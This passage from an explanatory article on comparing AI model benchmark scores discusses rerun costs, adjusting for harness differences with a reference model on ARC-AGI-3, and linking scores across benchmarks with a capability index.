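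Reruns are also expensive. ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra on one benchmark add up to about $360,000 at retail prices. Some reruns are impossible because developers have withdrawn the old models, and outsiders may not have access to the private scaffold behind a published score. A rerun also can't fix a faulty benchmark. If a model's training data included the answers, the model will have the same advantage in the new setup.

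### Testing a reference model in both setups

When neither model can be rerun, an evaluator can run a third one in both setups to see which is easier. Suppose A's 70% came from setup 1 and B's 74% from setup 2, and a reference model scores 60% in setup 1 and 65% in setup 2. Setup 2 looks 5 points easier, so the adjusted gap is

(74 − 70) − (65 − 60) = −1 point

Adjusting for the possible 5-point bias found with the reference model puts A ahead by one point. But the adjustment adds two more uncertain scores. With 500 tasks and no pairing, the standard error rises from 2.8 to 4.2 points, and the interval widens to −1 ± 8 points.

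The more serious difficulty is that the adjustment assumes B gains as much from setup 2 as the reference model does. Nobody has tested B in setup 1. The calculation estimates that it would score 74 − 5, or 69%, but its actual score there depends on its own gain:

| B's gain from setup 2 | B's score in setup 1 | Actual gap in setup 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 74% | B leads by 4 |
| 5 points, like the reference model | 69% | A leads by 1 |
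| 12 points | 62% | A leads by 8 |

All four observed scores are the same in every row, so no calculation based on them can distinguish the rows. The error in the adjusted gap is B's gain minus the reference model's gain, a difference called the model-by-setup interaction. Repeated tests of the reference model would give a precise estimate of its own gain but no information about B's.

This error can be large on ARC-AGI-3. By Faisal's figures, the adapter raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by 29.7 points. Subtracting that gain from Gemini 4 Argon's 97.5% with the adapter gives an estimate of 67.8% in the Standard harness, 18 points above its actual score of 49.8%. For GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model from the developer of GPT-6.2 Astra, the same method gives 70.2%, but the actual score was 62.7%. Part of the error arises because all these models score close to 100% with the adapter, which hides how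 much more some of them might have improved.

A reference model from the same developer may therefore be a better guide, though two cases are weak evidence. Using several reference models is safer still. If their gains range from 2 to 9 points, the evaluator can use that spread to set the allowance in the margin. If their gains are all close to 5, correcting by 5 is reasonable, though B's gain could still be different.

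### Linking scores across benchmarks

When two models share no benchmark, or only one that the reader distrusts, statistical linking estimates their relative ability from all the tests that connect them through other models. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with the S-shaped curve from educational testing that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use for capability, but applies it to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. A model's expected score is 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Fitting finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best match the whole table of scores, even if many cells are empty.

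Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and a linking model scores 50% on the first and 73% on the second. The second benchmark is then one unit easier on this scale. If model X scores 73% on the first and model Y scores 73% on the second, X is one unit more capable than Y despite their equal scores, because Y only matched the linking model on the easier benchmark.

The method combines many benchmarks, which dilutes the effect of one odd setup, so it is useful for broad comparisons and long-term trends. It works less well if the errors are all in the same direction, as they would be if one developer always put more effort into elicitation than its rivals. The curve also has no term for how well a model suits a particular setup. An evaluator could enter the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses as separate benchmarks with separate difficulties. That would account for the adapter being easier in general,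 but not for it helping Gemini more than GPT. Scores close to 100% add little information, because a strong model and a much stronger one both reach them.

A single capability score also doesn't show what a model is good at, and it depends on which benchmarks go into it. MindStudio reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's index, but in OpenAI's own launch table Astra scores 61.2 on another composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.7. A reader who wants to know which model repairs software better would learn more from one paired rerun on software tasks than from either index.
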